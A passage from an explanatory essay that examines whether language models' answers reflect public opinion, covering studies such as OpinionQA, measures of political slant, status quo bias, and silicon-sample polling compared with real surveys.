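Crude interference of that kind is easy to spot, but an owner who had a model leave out an awkward topic, or always put one side's argument first, might escape notice for much longer. Newspaper owners have long done similar things, and From Arse to Elbow describes chatbots as a subtler version of the same influence. Anyone can put two front pages side by side, but chatbot conversations are private and their wording varies, so outsiders have to ask the same questions many times and compare the results to find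 a bias.

### Variety, falsehood and asking for dissent

Defenders of language models can respond to the claim that chatbots narrow public debate by pointing out that some of the variety on social media consists of conspiracy theories, which chatbots almost never endorse. The public does not become less informed when false claims become rarer.

Rare ideas are sometimes true, though. Peterson mentions Aristarchus of Samos, who proposed in the 3rd century BCE that the Earth goes round the Sun, and suggests that scholars might have reconsidered the idea sooner if their predecessors had not neglected his works. It matters whether a model omits a claim because the evidence is against it or only because few people have written about it, but a user can't tell which from a single answer.

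Users can also ask for dissenting views, and Peterson tested how well this worked with models from early 2024. He asked them what human well-being depends on according to philosophers, then scored how evenly their answers spread across the possible thinkers and traditions, with 1 being perfectly even. Adding the word "diverse" to the question did not help, and GPT-3.5's score fell from 0.55 to 0.37. Asking separately about 34 regions and traditions raised the average across models from 0.55 to 0.86, though part of that rise was inevitable because questions about China and the Islamic world call for different names. Newer models may respond better to a simple request for variety, but someone who has never heard of Yoruba philosophy is unlikely to ask about it.

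Developers could do some of this work for users. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues suggest having several models with different perspectives debate one another, or using models to find gaps in human expertise. If this works, narrow answers are partly the result of design choices that companies could change.

### Every summary loses something

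The same article compares large models with libraries, markets, bureaucracies and elections, all of which let people use information that others hold. A market price condenses the circumstances of countless producers and buyers into one number, and an election condenses millions of opinions into a result. These summaries are "lossy", meaning that they leave things out and nobody can reconstruct the original from them. The authors regard language models as lossy summaries of the text people have written. This comparison does not depend on their more disputed claim that larger versions of these models will never become intelligent agents.

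Leaving out detail makes a summary usable, but it can also hide a danger. Farrell and colleagues cite central banks, which reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market before the crisis of 2008. They leave open whether language models will make culture more uniform or more fragmented. They note that Max Weber feared the deadening effect of markets and bureaucracies, while John Stuart Mill hoped that trade would introduce people to other ways of life.

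Polls and newspapers also leave things out, so critics have to show that a language model leaves out more, or something more important. A poll that asks whether people agree with free childcare records how many do, but not why. A model's answer can set out the reasons, but it usually doesn't show how many people hold each view. The model's answer may be the better summary for someone trying to understand the dispute, but a politician who wants to know what voters will accept needs the poll.

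People also created institutions to limit the damage that the older summaries do. Farrell and colleagues mention editors, peer review and libel law for print, and election law for democracies. These took sustained effort to create and needed constant revision. Similar institutions for language models could make their summaries more accurate and give people a way to complain about bad ones, but a summary would still not be a decision made by the public.

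### What a perfect summary would still lack

If a model's answers matched the views of the population exactly, including those of the smallest minorities, the narrowing argument would no longer apply to it, but the substitution argument still would. Farrell explains why using Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation*. Pitkin objects to theorists who want an assembly to resemble the nation as a map resembles the land, because such an assembly only gives information about the public, which "entails neither authorization nor accountability". Voters authorise a member of parliament to act for them and can later remove that person, but they have no such control over an accurate description of their views.

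Farrell applies this to an OpenAI call for experiments in which representative groups would discuss how AI should behave. One proposed question was whether a model should by default reflect the views of a median individual. OpenAI did not intend the results to be binding, at least at first. Farrell points out that the public would not have chosen such a group to act for it, and that the group might break up before anyone else learned what it had decided.

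Farrell and Han (2025), in *AI and Democratic Publics*, add that people usually form political opinions with others, in families, churches, unions and parties, and revise them as they bargain. Following the philosopher John Dewey, they describe a public as the people affected by a problem who recognise it and act together to solve it. Their main target is research that uses AI to improve assemblies of randomly chosen citizens, but their examples also show that a chatbot's answer can't provide this bargaining and joint action.

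One example is the American system for allocating donated kidneys, where the weight given to age or medical history can determine who lives. Doctors and scientists dominated the early debate over a new algorithm, then had to include patients and donor families with different ideas of fairness. It took a decade to reach a compromise that most participants could accept. A current chatbot could list the main ethical positions in seconds, perhaps more fairly than any of the participants, but it could not have given patients and surgeons a reason to accept a result that some of them disliked.

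The other example is ISAIAH, a multi-faith coalition in Minnesota. When the Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, many of its progressive Christians were furious, while its Muslim coalition and parts of its rural membership supported the ruling. The leaders had met regularly for years to negotiate their differences, and they decided to stay together. The following year, a wider alliance that included ISAIAH helped pass a large package of social legislation with a one-seat majority in the state Senate. A poll taken in 2022 could have measured the disagreement accurately without indicating that the members would keep working together.

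Defenders of chatbots can fairly reply that most political life is much less impressive than this. Farrell and Han admit that ISAIAH is not typical and that Americans mostly experience politics as a spectacle. Organised groups can also do great harm, as when civic associations in Weimar Germany helped the Nazis rise. Someone who asks a chatbot about a ballot measure might otherwise have asked nobody, and might go to a meeting better informed. To show that chatbots are replacing political participation, researchers would need evidence that chatbot users join fewer groups or discuss politics less with other people. Farrell and Han treat the effect of AI on such groups as an open question. They worry that campaigns will use it to send each voter a different message instead of building lasting alliances, but think it might also help members of a group find common ground.

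Polls don't authorise anyone either, but few people object to them on that ground, because nobody treats a poll result as a law. So the substitution argument is strongest when officials treat a model's output as the public's decision, and much weaker when a citizen uses a model to prepare for an argument with other citizens.

Some political philosophers would keep language models well away from formal democratic decisions but let them strengthen the informal public sphere, where people look for information, organise and hold their leaders to account. On this view, a model should not cast votes or decide what goes into a law, but it could explain a bill in plain language or help residents compare a mayor's promises with the council's records.

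The effect of language models on public consultations is harder to judge. Suppose a council receives 10,000 comments on a new road and asks a model to summarise them. The councillors still make the formal decision. But if three residents wrote that the road would cut off the only step-free route to a clinic, and the summary left this out because so few people mentioned it, the councillors would vote without knowing about the problem. The residents could still vote against the councillors at the next election, but they might never learn that nobody had read their comments.

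## Do models' own answers match what the public thinks?

Noah Smith claims that language models give people something close to the country's average view. His claim assumes that a model's default answer combines opinions that many people hold. Researchers can test that assumption by giving a model the questions from an opinion poll and comparing its answers with the poll's results. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) developed a method for this, which later studies have adapted, and a dataset called OpinionQA.

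### How OpinionQA works

The researchers took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 surveys that Pew ran between 2017 and 2021 on subjects ranging from gun ownership to trust in scientists. Pew records details about its respondents, so the researchers could calculate how opinion divided within 60 groups, such as Democrats, widowed people and people over 65, as well as in the United States as a whole. They put the same questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs.

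The researchers gave each model a question with lettered options and recorded the probability it assigned to each letter as the next token, instead of asking for a written reply. They left out the option to refuse and rescaled the other probabilities to sum to one. If a model gave "agree" a probability of 0.7 and "disagree" 0.3, they treated it like a population in which 70% agree. A model could therefore match a divided public exactly, even though a user would see only one answer at a time.

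Survey options usually have an order, and the score takes account of it. If everyone in a poll answers "a great deal", a model that picks "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that picks "not at all". Santurkar and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, W, which is the least movement needed to turn one set of answers into the other. Moving everybody by one option counts as a distance of 1. With N options, the largest possible distance is N − 1, so the score for each question is:

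score = 1 − W(model, public) / (N − 1)

The researchers averaged this over all the questions. A score of 1 means the model's probabilities match the public's answers perfectly, and 0 means they are as far apart as the scale allows.

Suppose the public splits 30/10/20/10/30 on a question with five options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and a model always picks the middle option. If the options count as 1 to 5, the public and the model both average 3, so comparing averages would show no difference, even though 80% of people gave an answer that the model never gives. To turn the public's answers into the model's, 60% of people would have to move by two options and 20% by one. The distance is therefore 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.4, and the score is 1 − 1.4/4 = 0.65.

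Other models would score as follows on the same question.

| How the model answers | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always "strongly agree" | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| Always the middle option | 1.4 | 0.65 |
| Each option 20% of the time | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| 30/10/20/10/30, like the public | 0 | 1.00 |

A model that answered at random would score 0.95 here. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned what people think, and scores from surveys with different questions are hard to compare.

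### Before and after human feedback

None of the nine models' answers closely matched American public opinion. Each of the 60 groups had views closer to those of the country as a whole than any model's answers were. For most models, the gap with the public was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change.

The base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics. The answers of OpenAI's models post-trained with human feedback were closest to those of people who were liberal, well educated, well paid and not religious. AI21's feedback-trained model stayed much like its base models, so post-training does not always cause this shift. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's published description of its raters fitted the new pattern, since many were young and had degrees, and almost none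 were over 65. They could not show that the raters caused the shift, because OpenAI had not disclosed who rated answers for the models it sold.

The scores of two OpenAI models show that the change involved more than a move to the left.

| Political group | davinci, a base model | text-davinci-003, after human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
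| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The newer model, text-davinci-003, was closest to liberals, but it represented even them less well than the older one did because it typically gave more than 99% of the probability to a single option. For instance, it gave a probability above 0.99 to approving of Joe Biden, although Democrats were divided. If a group splits 60–40 on a question with two options, a model that always gives the majority's answer scores 0.6, while one that splits evenly scores 0.9. Training can therefore move a model's preferred answer towards a group's majority view and still lower its score for that group. The two models differ in more than their feedback training, so the table can't isolate the effect of that training.

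The lean also varied by subject, and on religion text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives. All nine models poorly represented people over 65, widowed people and frequent worshippers. Santurkar and colleagues nevertheless advised developers against simply maximising the score, because a model that reproduced public opinion exactly would also reproduce the public's prejudices.

### Newer models and other publics

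OpinionQA used only American surveys, and the models it tested are long out of date. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) applied the same score to Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories. GPT-4o-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two inexpensive models since replaced by newer ones, scored about 0.95 on questions that did not mention religion and about 0.90 on those that did.

These figures look much better than the American ones, but much of the difference may come from how the score is calculated. A small version of Meta's Llama scored 0.95 in Taiwan, yet its Hellinger distance from Taiwanese opinion was 0.86, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. Peterson used the same measure in the simulation of knowledge collapse. The two figures may not cover the same questions, but the researchers concluded that Llama had failed to represent the population. Asking in the local language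 helped a little. For Google's Gemma 3 in Sri Lanka, one measure of distance fell from 0.47 to 0.32 when the questions were in Sinhala instead of English, but the Hellinger distance fell only from 0.49 to 0.47.

Swiss citizens vote on individual laws several times a year, so models' answers can be compared with referendum results. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 federal referenda held between 2021 and 2026, and told them to answer only yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time in German and was excluded from the comparison. Of the other eight, GPT-5.4 sided with the winners most often, in 97.9% of the votes, and Grok least often, in 60.4%.

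The press reported all these votes, and GPT-5.4's training text probably includes some of the coverage, which makes its result less remarkable. Barmettler checked whether models did worse on referenda held after their release and found no significant drop. However, the check is weak because there were only eight later referenda for Llama, which matched 62.5% of those results and 75% of the earlier ones.

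A model could also pick the winner of every referendum without matching how voters were divided. If it always voted with the majority, its OpinionQA score on each referendum would equal the winning side's share, which ranged from 50.4% to 84.1%. Its score on the closest vote would therefore be only 0.504.

Models may also reflect what people talk about more than what they want. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok to divide social budgets for Spain and Germany. The models favoured housing and youth unemployment over pensions and healthcare. The researchers think this mirrors public discourse, where the housing crisis gets far more attention than pensions. This would be expected if training text resembles public debate more than public opinion, but only polls could show whether Spaniards and Germans share these priorities. GPT-4o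 and DeepSeek adapted little to the two countries even though the prompts described each one, which is hard to explain if their answers reflect national opinion.

### Political slant

Most studies of current models compare them with parties or ideologies rather than the whole public, and they usually find that the models lean left. Barmettler gave 66 models the questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice application, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. All 66 models, whether from China or the West, formed a tight group to the left of the parliamentary average. But elected politicians are not a sample of voters, so this does not measure how far the models are from the Swiss public.

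On the questionnaire, the models tended to agree most with the Social Democrats and the Greens. When the same models had to decide on actual laws in the referenda, most agreed more with two parties nearer the centre, the Centre and the Liberals. A model's position on the questionnaire did not help predict which side it took in the referenda. One possible reason for the shift is that left-wing parties recommend change more often than other Swiss parties do. A model might support more climate protection in principle but reject a particular climate law when given the details.

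Another approach is to ask users whether the answers seem slanted. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes a study in which Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans rate replies to 30 political questions from 24 models made by eight companies. On 18 of the questions, users thought that nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant at all eight companies and Democrats saw a milder one at seven, so the result probably doesn't only reflect conservatives' distrust of technology companies.

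One reply from an Alibaba model argued for abolishing the death penalty because it gives people no second chance. The reply did not mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime, and users rated it as left-leaning. Such ratings measure perceived slant rather than distance from public opinion. If 60% of the public wanted free childcare, an argument for it could seem left-wing to most readers and still express the majority view. Hall also points out that an answer people perceive as neutral may be factually wrong.

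The evidence on Grok is mixed. Users in that study rated xAI's models as the second most left-leaning, after OpenAI's, but Burn-Murdoch's 2026 experiment placed Grok to the right of most users. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites some evaluations that put Grok among the left-leaning majority of models and another that found it was the only right-leaning model of eight. This may be partly because xAI keeps changing Grok, so a finding about one version may not apply to the next.

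A single left–right scale can also hide differences between models. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that closed models were markedly more progressive on cultural questions than models anyone can download. They recommend measuring several dimensions separately.

### The objection to multiple-choice tests

People rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions. Critics of multiple-choice tests argue that a model's choice may depend as much on the format as on the subject, and that the model may answer differently in its own words.

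The order of options can distort a result. If a model has no lean on an issue but gives the first option a probability of 0.6 whatever that option says, it will appear to favour a policy by 60 to 40 when "agree" comes first and to oppose it by 60 to 40 when "disagree" comes first. Wording can also affect results. Barmettler cites work by Röttger and colleagues, who found that models' results on the Political Compass, a popular online test, behaved like a "spinning arrow" when the prompt changed. Shankar and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which changes to the prompt format and the choice of questions could completely reverse the scores.

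The probabilities of the answer letters also cover only part of what a model might write. In OpinionQA, they added up to at least 30% on average, so for some models much of the rest may have gone to text that did not answer the question. Santurkar and colleagues found that their main results held when they changed the prompts and the order of the options, but they left open whether the same lean would appear in a conversation.

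Several later studies have looked at free text. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) examined what six chatbots wrote about issues in the 2026 Swedish election. GPT's texts were usually balanced or ambivalent, while Grok and DeepSeek more often wrote text that only supported a proposal. Grok was the only one of the six whose answers were equally close to the positions of the Social Democrats and the right-wing Moderates. The paper compares this with a similar American test by Röttger and colleagues, in which every model was closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. The American result is especially useful because Röttger had earlier been one of the main critics of multiple-choice tests.

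But free-text answers also show that many chatbots decline to take a side, which a forced choice conceals. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) asked six current models "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed each twice for a direct answer. Declining included setting out both sides without endorsing either. When the user had revealed no views of their own, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek, Mistral and Gemma declined every time, Grok 4.3 declined 98% of the time, and GPT-5.5 declined only 2% of the time. GPT-5.5's first answers averaged 6.79 on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

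GPT, Claude and Grok nearly always gave an opinion when asked about pineapple on pizza, and all three leaned in favour. Timoneda concludes that silence on abortion is due to policy, not inability. The feedback-trained models in OpinionQA, however, chose the option to refuse as rarely as 1–2% of the time. The two sets of models are three years apart, so the test format can't account for the whole difference, but a test that forces a choice would misdescribe what most of the newer chatbots tell users about abortion.

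The evidence for a leftward lean holds up fairly well against the objection. The lean appears in multiple-choice questionnaires, in written texts and in users' ratings of full replies, although Grok is a partial exception and the lean largely disappeared in the Swiss referenda. Comparisons between models are also fairly reliable, because phrasing can change many individual answers without changing which models are further left on average. Barmettler reports that Sakhawat and colleagues found that the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in results, and phrasing less than 2%.

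Exact scores are less trustworthy. A representativeness score of 0.70 describes a model's answers to one set of questions in one format, and it doesn't mean the model agrees with 70% of the public. The score also has no clear meaning for a chatbot that declines to answer.

A model's answer can change with the language even when the question and the format stay the same. In the Swiss referenda, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 97.9% of the votes, but Mistral did so on only half of them. Mistral answered yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh, although it also refused 42% of the Romansh questions. The differences between languages in the models' answers did not match the actual voting differences between German-speaking and French-speaking cantons. So Mistral's default answer, at least, can't be a stable summary of Swiss opinion.

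### Existing policies and new ones

In October 2026, Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović reported that chatbots were about twice as likely to back a policy when told that it already existed. Their study, *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, appeared in *Environmental Research Communications*. Status quo bias is the tendency to demand stronger reasons for changing something than for leaving it alone.

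In an example from ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a political staffer asks a chatbot whether operators should have to stop their wind turbines while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against the rule. When the rule already exists and the staffer asks about repealing it, the same chatbot advises keeping it, even though the trade-off between protecting birds and reducing emissions is the same.

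The researchers wrote 24 scenarios of this kind, covering four topics, three types of user and two phrasings. They ran each one with every whole-number trade-off from 1% to 100%, once as a new policy and once as an existing one. That made 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots, or 28,800 responses. Another AI model classified each response as favouring going ahead, favouring backtracking or unclear, and one researcher checked a sample by hand.

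The chatbots favoured going ahead about 70% of the time when the policy existed and about 34% when it was new. On average, the odds of a favourable answer were 7.5 times higher for existing policies. The two percentages imply an odds ratio of about 4.5, so the published figure probably adjusts for differences between scenarios. Only 6.2% of the variation depended on which chatbot was answering, and two newer models showed the same pattern. The percentages mean little on their own because they average over trade-offs from trivial to total, but the gap between them is more informative because both versions used the same trade-offs.

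ScholarPeer reports no strong sign of the bias in advice on recipes or home heating. The chatbots were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to someone whose old car was electric, but the researchers regard that result as tentative.

Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 Swiss referendum proposals and Mistral on 8, and each rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. This looks like a bias against change, since a no vote usually keeps the law as it is. But none of the other models leaned significantly towards yes or no. GPT-5.4 approved 48% of the proposals and Claude 50%. When Grok received the full official text, including the arguments for and against, its share of yes votes rose from 6% to 25%.

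Chatbots' reluctance to recommend change does not by itself show that they differ from the public, because people have a status quo bias too. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) compares chatbots' recommendations with what people buy. Chatbots recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway, where the cars sell very well, than to users in Canada. In both countries, though, the chatbots recommended electric cars less often than people were already buying them. This suggests that the chatbots lag behind consumers, although people who buy new cars are not a representative sample of the public.

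PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes a closer comparison from research on moral dilemmas. People often prefer doing nothing to taking action, and the models had the same preference more strongly. Unlike people's answers, the models' answers also depended on whether "yes" or "no" meant taking action. This could matter for the turbine example, where a chatbot that said no to everything would reject both the new policy and its repeal. A tendency to say no is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the University of Waterloo says that the models answered "yes" 70% of the time when asked whether to proceed with an existing plan.

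Framing can also make a model look more representative than it is. If a survey had described half of its policies as new and half as existing, these chatbots would have backed 52% of them overall. If the public were evenly divided under both descriptions, the chatbots would have seemed almost perfectly representative, despite being 20 points too favourable to existing policies and 16 points too unfavourable to new ones. To test whether the public is equally sensitive to the description, researchers would need to give people the same 24 scenarios, describing the policies as new to half the participants and as existing to the other half.

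## Can a model imitating respondents replace a poll?

A model may be able to predict how a retired farmer or a young nurse would answer a survey even if its default answers are far from public opinion. Some companies now sell such predictions as a cheaper kind of poll. They use synthetic respondents, which are models told to answer a survey as a person with given characteristics. Researchers call a set of them a silicon sample. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, says that several start-ups and hundreds of research papers now pursue this idea.

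Silicon samples are attractive partly because they cost less than polls, since they take minutes and need no interviewers. Dimock (2026) writes in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* that the cost of high-quality polling has risen rapidly, so pollsters do less of it, and some states and localities have no reliable polls.

### How silicon sampling works

Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, has tested the method several times. Its first test started from a survey of 1,500 American adults in June 2025 and had these steps:

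1. The researchers took each person's demographic and political characteristics from the survey.
2. They put the characteristics into a prompt that told a language model to answer as that person. Such a prompt might describe a 58-year-old married man in rural Ohio who left school at 18 and usually votes Republican.
3. The model answered the survey questions once for each of the 1,500 people.
4. The researchers added up the answers for the whole sample and for groups within it.
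5. They compared these totals with what the real people had said.

Pollsters usually weight answers before adding them up, and users of silicon samples can do the same. If y is 1 for a respondent who agrees and 0 for one who doesn't, and w is that respondent's weight, then:

share who agree = Σ(w × y) / Σw

Suppose graduates make up 60% of a sample but only 40% of the population, and that 70% of graduates and 50% of other people agree with a policy. The unweighted result is 62% agreement. Weighting graduates to count for 40% of the total lowers it to 58%. Weighting corrects the mix of people but not their answers, so if the model is wrong about graduates, the weighted result will be wrong too.

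A digital twin is a synthetic respondent that imitates one particular person, often using that person's answers to earlier surveys. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) calls this approach particularly promising because most earlier research relied on generic characters defined mainly by demographics.

### Early hopes and warnings

Argyle and colleagues reported an influential early success in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They wrote descriptions of thousands of people who took part in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, between 2012 and 2020, then asked a model how each person had voted. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026) reports that the model's answers matched the real votes 90% of the time.

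American votes are unusually easy to predict, though, because you can usually guess how someone voted from the party they identify with. Verasight adds that, as with the Swiss referenda, tests on past votes can't show whether a model is predicting the results or recalling them.

*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) compared ChatGPT's answers with responses to the same academic survey. The averages were close, but the synthetic answers varied much less. Such data can therefore match the public's average opinion while understating how divided people are.

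The synthetic data also misrepresented who held which opinions. *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*, an article for campaign professionals (Porter, 2026), reports that 48% of the relationships researchers estimated from synthetic answers differed significantly from those in the human data. Nearly a third of those that differed pointed in the opposite direction. A campaign relying on such data might conclude that older voters like a policy more than younger ones when the reverse is true.

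Adjusting the prompt also changed the results, and the same prompt gave different results over three months. The questions and the descriptions of respondents stayed the same, and the people described had answered years earlier, so these differences did not reflect a change in opinion, as they might in a repeated poll.

The model in that study, GPT-3.5 Turbo, is now very old. Its failures matter today only if newer models share them.

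### The Pew study

In September 2026, Pew published *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether digital twins could reproduce the results of high-quality polls. The researchers gave profiles of survey respondents to more than one AI model and asked questions about current events as well as more familiar ones.

The report concluded that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Its chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* adds that synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

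On a contested question, a false consensus may do more harm than an ordinary error of a few points. If 70% of people support a new law and a silicon sample puts support at 97%, the sample is right that a majority is in favour, but a politician who believed its figure would be unprepared for the three people in ten who object.

Errors about particular groups are easy to miss because they may barely affect the national figure. If a group makes up 12% of the population and the model is wrong about it by 15 points, the national figure is off by only 1.8 points. A client who checked the silicon sample against a national poll would probably be satisfied, and might then use it to estimate that group's opinions.

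The exaggerated group differences suggest that the models relied on stereotypes. Recht jokes that language models predict the same answers for all computer science professors in their forties who write a blog. Knowing someone's age, race and party helps predict their opinions, but many people disagree with most of those who share their characteristics, and a model that always gives a group's typical answer omits their views.

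Pew has an interest in this result because it is a polling organisation. *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (Deane, 2026) says that Pew's policy is for "real people, not machines" to answer its surveys. Recht likes the study but asks why anyone should assume that the human panel is right when the two samples differ. That is a fair question about differences of two or three points, because panels have errors too. The objection is weaker for the near-universal answers, since people disagree about most things and a panel would have to be badly wrong to miss a real consensus.

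Verasight's earlier tests had similar results. In the first, which FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes, several models' estimates of Donald Trump's approval and of voting intention were off by 4 to 23 percentage points. The average error for the main demographic groups was about 8 points, and the error on disapproval of Trump among Black respondents reached 15 points. Even the best model almost never answered "don't know", although about 3% of people did. Many more people may be undecided about an unfamiliar policy, and synthetic respondents who always have an opinion would hide that.

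A model can estimate a total fairly well and still be wrong about many individuals. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* notes that the best estimate of Trump's approval was about four points off, slightly more than the difference one might expect between two ordinary surveys. Yet the model had classified about 20% of the people who disapproved of Trump as not disapproving. Suppose 550 of 1,000 people disapprove and 450 approve. If a model moves 110 of the first group to "approve" and 70 of the second to "disapprove", it reports 510 who disapprove. The total is off by 4 points, but the model is wrong about 180 people, because most of its mistakes cancel.

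Giving the model more information about each person did not reliably solve the problem. In *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, Morris, Leff and Enns switched to GPT-5, had it reason step by step, and added people's turnout records and an answer to another attitude question. These changes did not always improve the results and sometimes made them worse.

In December 2025, Verasight also invited other pollsters and market researchers to submit questions, and put the questions to 2,000 adults and their synthetic counterparts. *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* reports that the synthetic respondents failed to reproduce human response patterns on both political and non-political subjects.

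### A test on elections that had not happened

In Verasight's test on the 2026 midterms, the results could not have been in the model's training data, because the researchers fixed their predictions five weeks before election day. They applied the method to 14 competitive Senate races using GPT-6-sol, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time.

The researchers began with a table that divides the electorate into 21 million cells, each representing people with a particular combination of characteristics. They adjusted the table to fit the 2024 election results and Pew's 2026 figures for how many Americans identify with each party. They then drew 1,000 synthetic voters for each state from the table and recorded the probability the model gave to each voting choice.

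They scored the predictions by root-mean-square error. If e is the difference between the predicted and the actual margin in one race, then over 14 races:

root-mean-square error = √(Σe² / 14)

Squaring makes large misses count for more. Misses of 2 and 10 points average 6, but their root-mean-square error is 7.2.

| | Silicon sample | Polling averages from the same date |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
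| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The polls did better on every measure, but not by much. A difference of one winner in 14 could easily be luck, and the actual margins came from preliminary results. The test covers only one way of building a silicon sample. Verasight sells human surveys, so it benefits when synthetic ones do worse. However, setting the predictions in advance gave its researchers less room to favour the polls.

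Most of the difference comes from the lean towards Republicans. The square of the total error equals the square of the average lean plus the variance around it. Removing the lean would leave an error of about 6 points for the silicon sample and about 5 for the polls. Forecasters couldn't have subtracted the lean beforehand, because nobody knew its size until the votes came in. The human polls leaned the same way. Keeter (2026), in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, found that pre-election polls generally had the direction right but understated the Democrats' advantage.

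The silicon sample made its largest errors on young voters, independents who lean towards neither party, and people who did not vote in 2024. A model has the least useful information about these people because their past votes and party are weak predictors of what they will do next. The researchers had also fitted the sample to the 2024 election, which the Republicans won, and this may have contributed to its Republican lean.

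Verasight regards elections as arguably the most favourable case for the method. Models can learn from decades of results and thousands of polls, and most voters stay with their party. A silicon sample that does slightly worse than polls on Senate races may do much worse on a new question, such as one about data centres, where opinion does not yet follow party lines.

Group differences were too small in the Verasight sample but too large among Pew's synthetic respondents. The Verasight sample usually had the direction of the differences right, with a correlation of 0.79 between its estimates and those of the CNN Voter Poll.

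The way researchers collect the answers could explain part of this. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy. A model that gives the most common answer for everyone in a party reports 100% and 0%, so a gap of 30 points becomes 100. If researchers use the model's probabilities instead, and it gives 0.60 for Democrats and 0.45 for Republicans, the gap shrinks to 15 points. Verasight used probabilities. The two studies also asked about different things, so this can't be the whole explanation, but it does mean a buyer can't assume that every silicon sample exaggerates the gap and correct for it.

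### Right totals, wrong people

Most of these tests compare totals, one question at a time. A silicon sample could match every total and still get the mix of respondents wrong. In October 2026, Kumagae and Kaneko drew attention to a "respondent coverage gap", which concerns whole sets of answers.

Suppose half of a population wants free childcare, half wants more spending on defence, and the two opinions are unrelated. A quarter of people would then want both, a quarter neither, and a quarter each one alone. A model that relies on party stereotypes might produce only left-wing respondents who want just the childcare and right-wing respondents who want just the defence spending. If it produced equal numbers of each, both totals would be correct at 50%. But the sample would leave out the half of the population who want both or neither, so a party using it to look for voters who want both would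 find none.

The opposite mistake is to treat answers as unrelated, which produces combinations of views that no real respondent holds. Suppose a town asks its residents whether to build a bypass and whether construction should start this year. Half want the bypass, and 30% want construction to start this year, all of them supporters of the bypass. If a model got both totals right but answered each question separately, 15% of its simulated residents (half of 30%) would oppose the bypass yet want construction to start this year, although no actual resident holds both views.

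A model can match a poll's totals on many questions and still be wrong about which answers go together. Ten yes-or-no questions allow 1,024 different sets of answers, and many ways of dividing people among those sets produce the same ten totals. To check which answers go together, a researcher needs a human survey that asked the same people all ten questions.

Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, ran such a check on 28 language models. They used 52 attitude questions from the 2024 General Social Survey, another long-running American survey, and calculated how strongly each pair of answers was correlated among real people and among synthetic ones. Political scientists call the extent to which one of a person's opinions predicts the others "constraint". Barrie and Cerina measured it partly by how much of the variation in all 52 answers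 a single underlying scale could account for. They found that the synthetic respondents distorted the structure of people's beliefs.

Whether the distortion matters depends on the use. A newspaper that wants to report support for free childcare needs only one total. A party trying to build a coalition, or a researcher studying why people distrust vaccines, needs to know which opinions the same people hold. A silicon sample could mislead them even if its totals were perfect.

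### Where silicon samples do well

The method works best on familiar questions that divide people by party. In Verasight's digital twin test, the synthetic totals came within about 2 points on familiar questions, but errors on newer ones reached 12.8 points. Someone who wanted a rough idea of Trump's approval in a place without polls might reasonably use a silicon sample, though familiar questions are also the most likely to have existing poll results.

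Some results from outside the United States are also good. Porter describes a 2025 study using Chilean survey data in which synthetic respondents did very well on certain questions about trust. But accuracy varied substantially between questions and demographic groups, and the researchers concluded that the method still needed careful calibration and more testing.

The most surprising successes come from predicting experiments. Recht lists a 2026 *Nature* article by Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*. He also describes new work by the economist Eva Vivalt in which models predicted the results of randomised trials with surprising accuracy. Researchers had registered these trials in advance and published the results in 2026, so the models are less likely to have memorised them.

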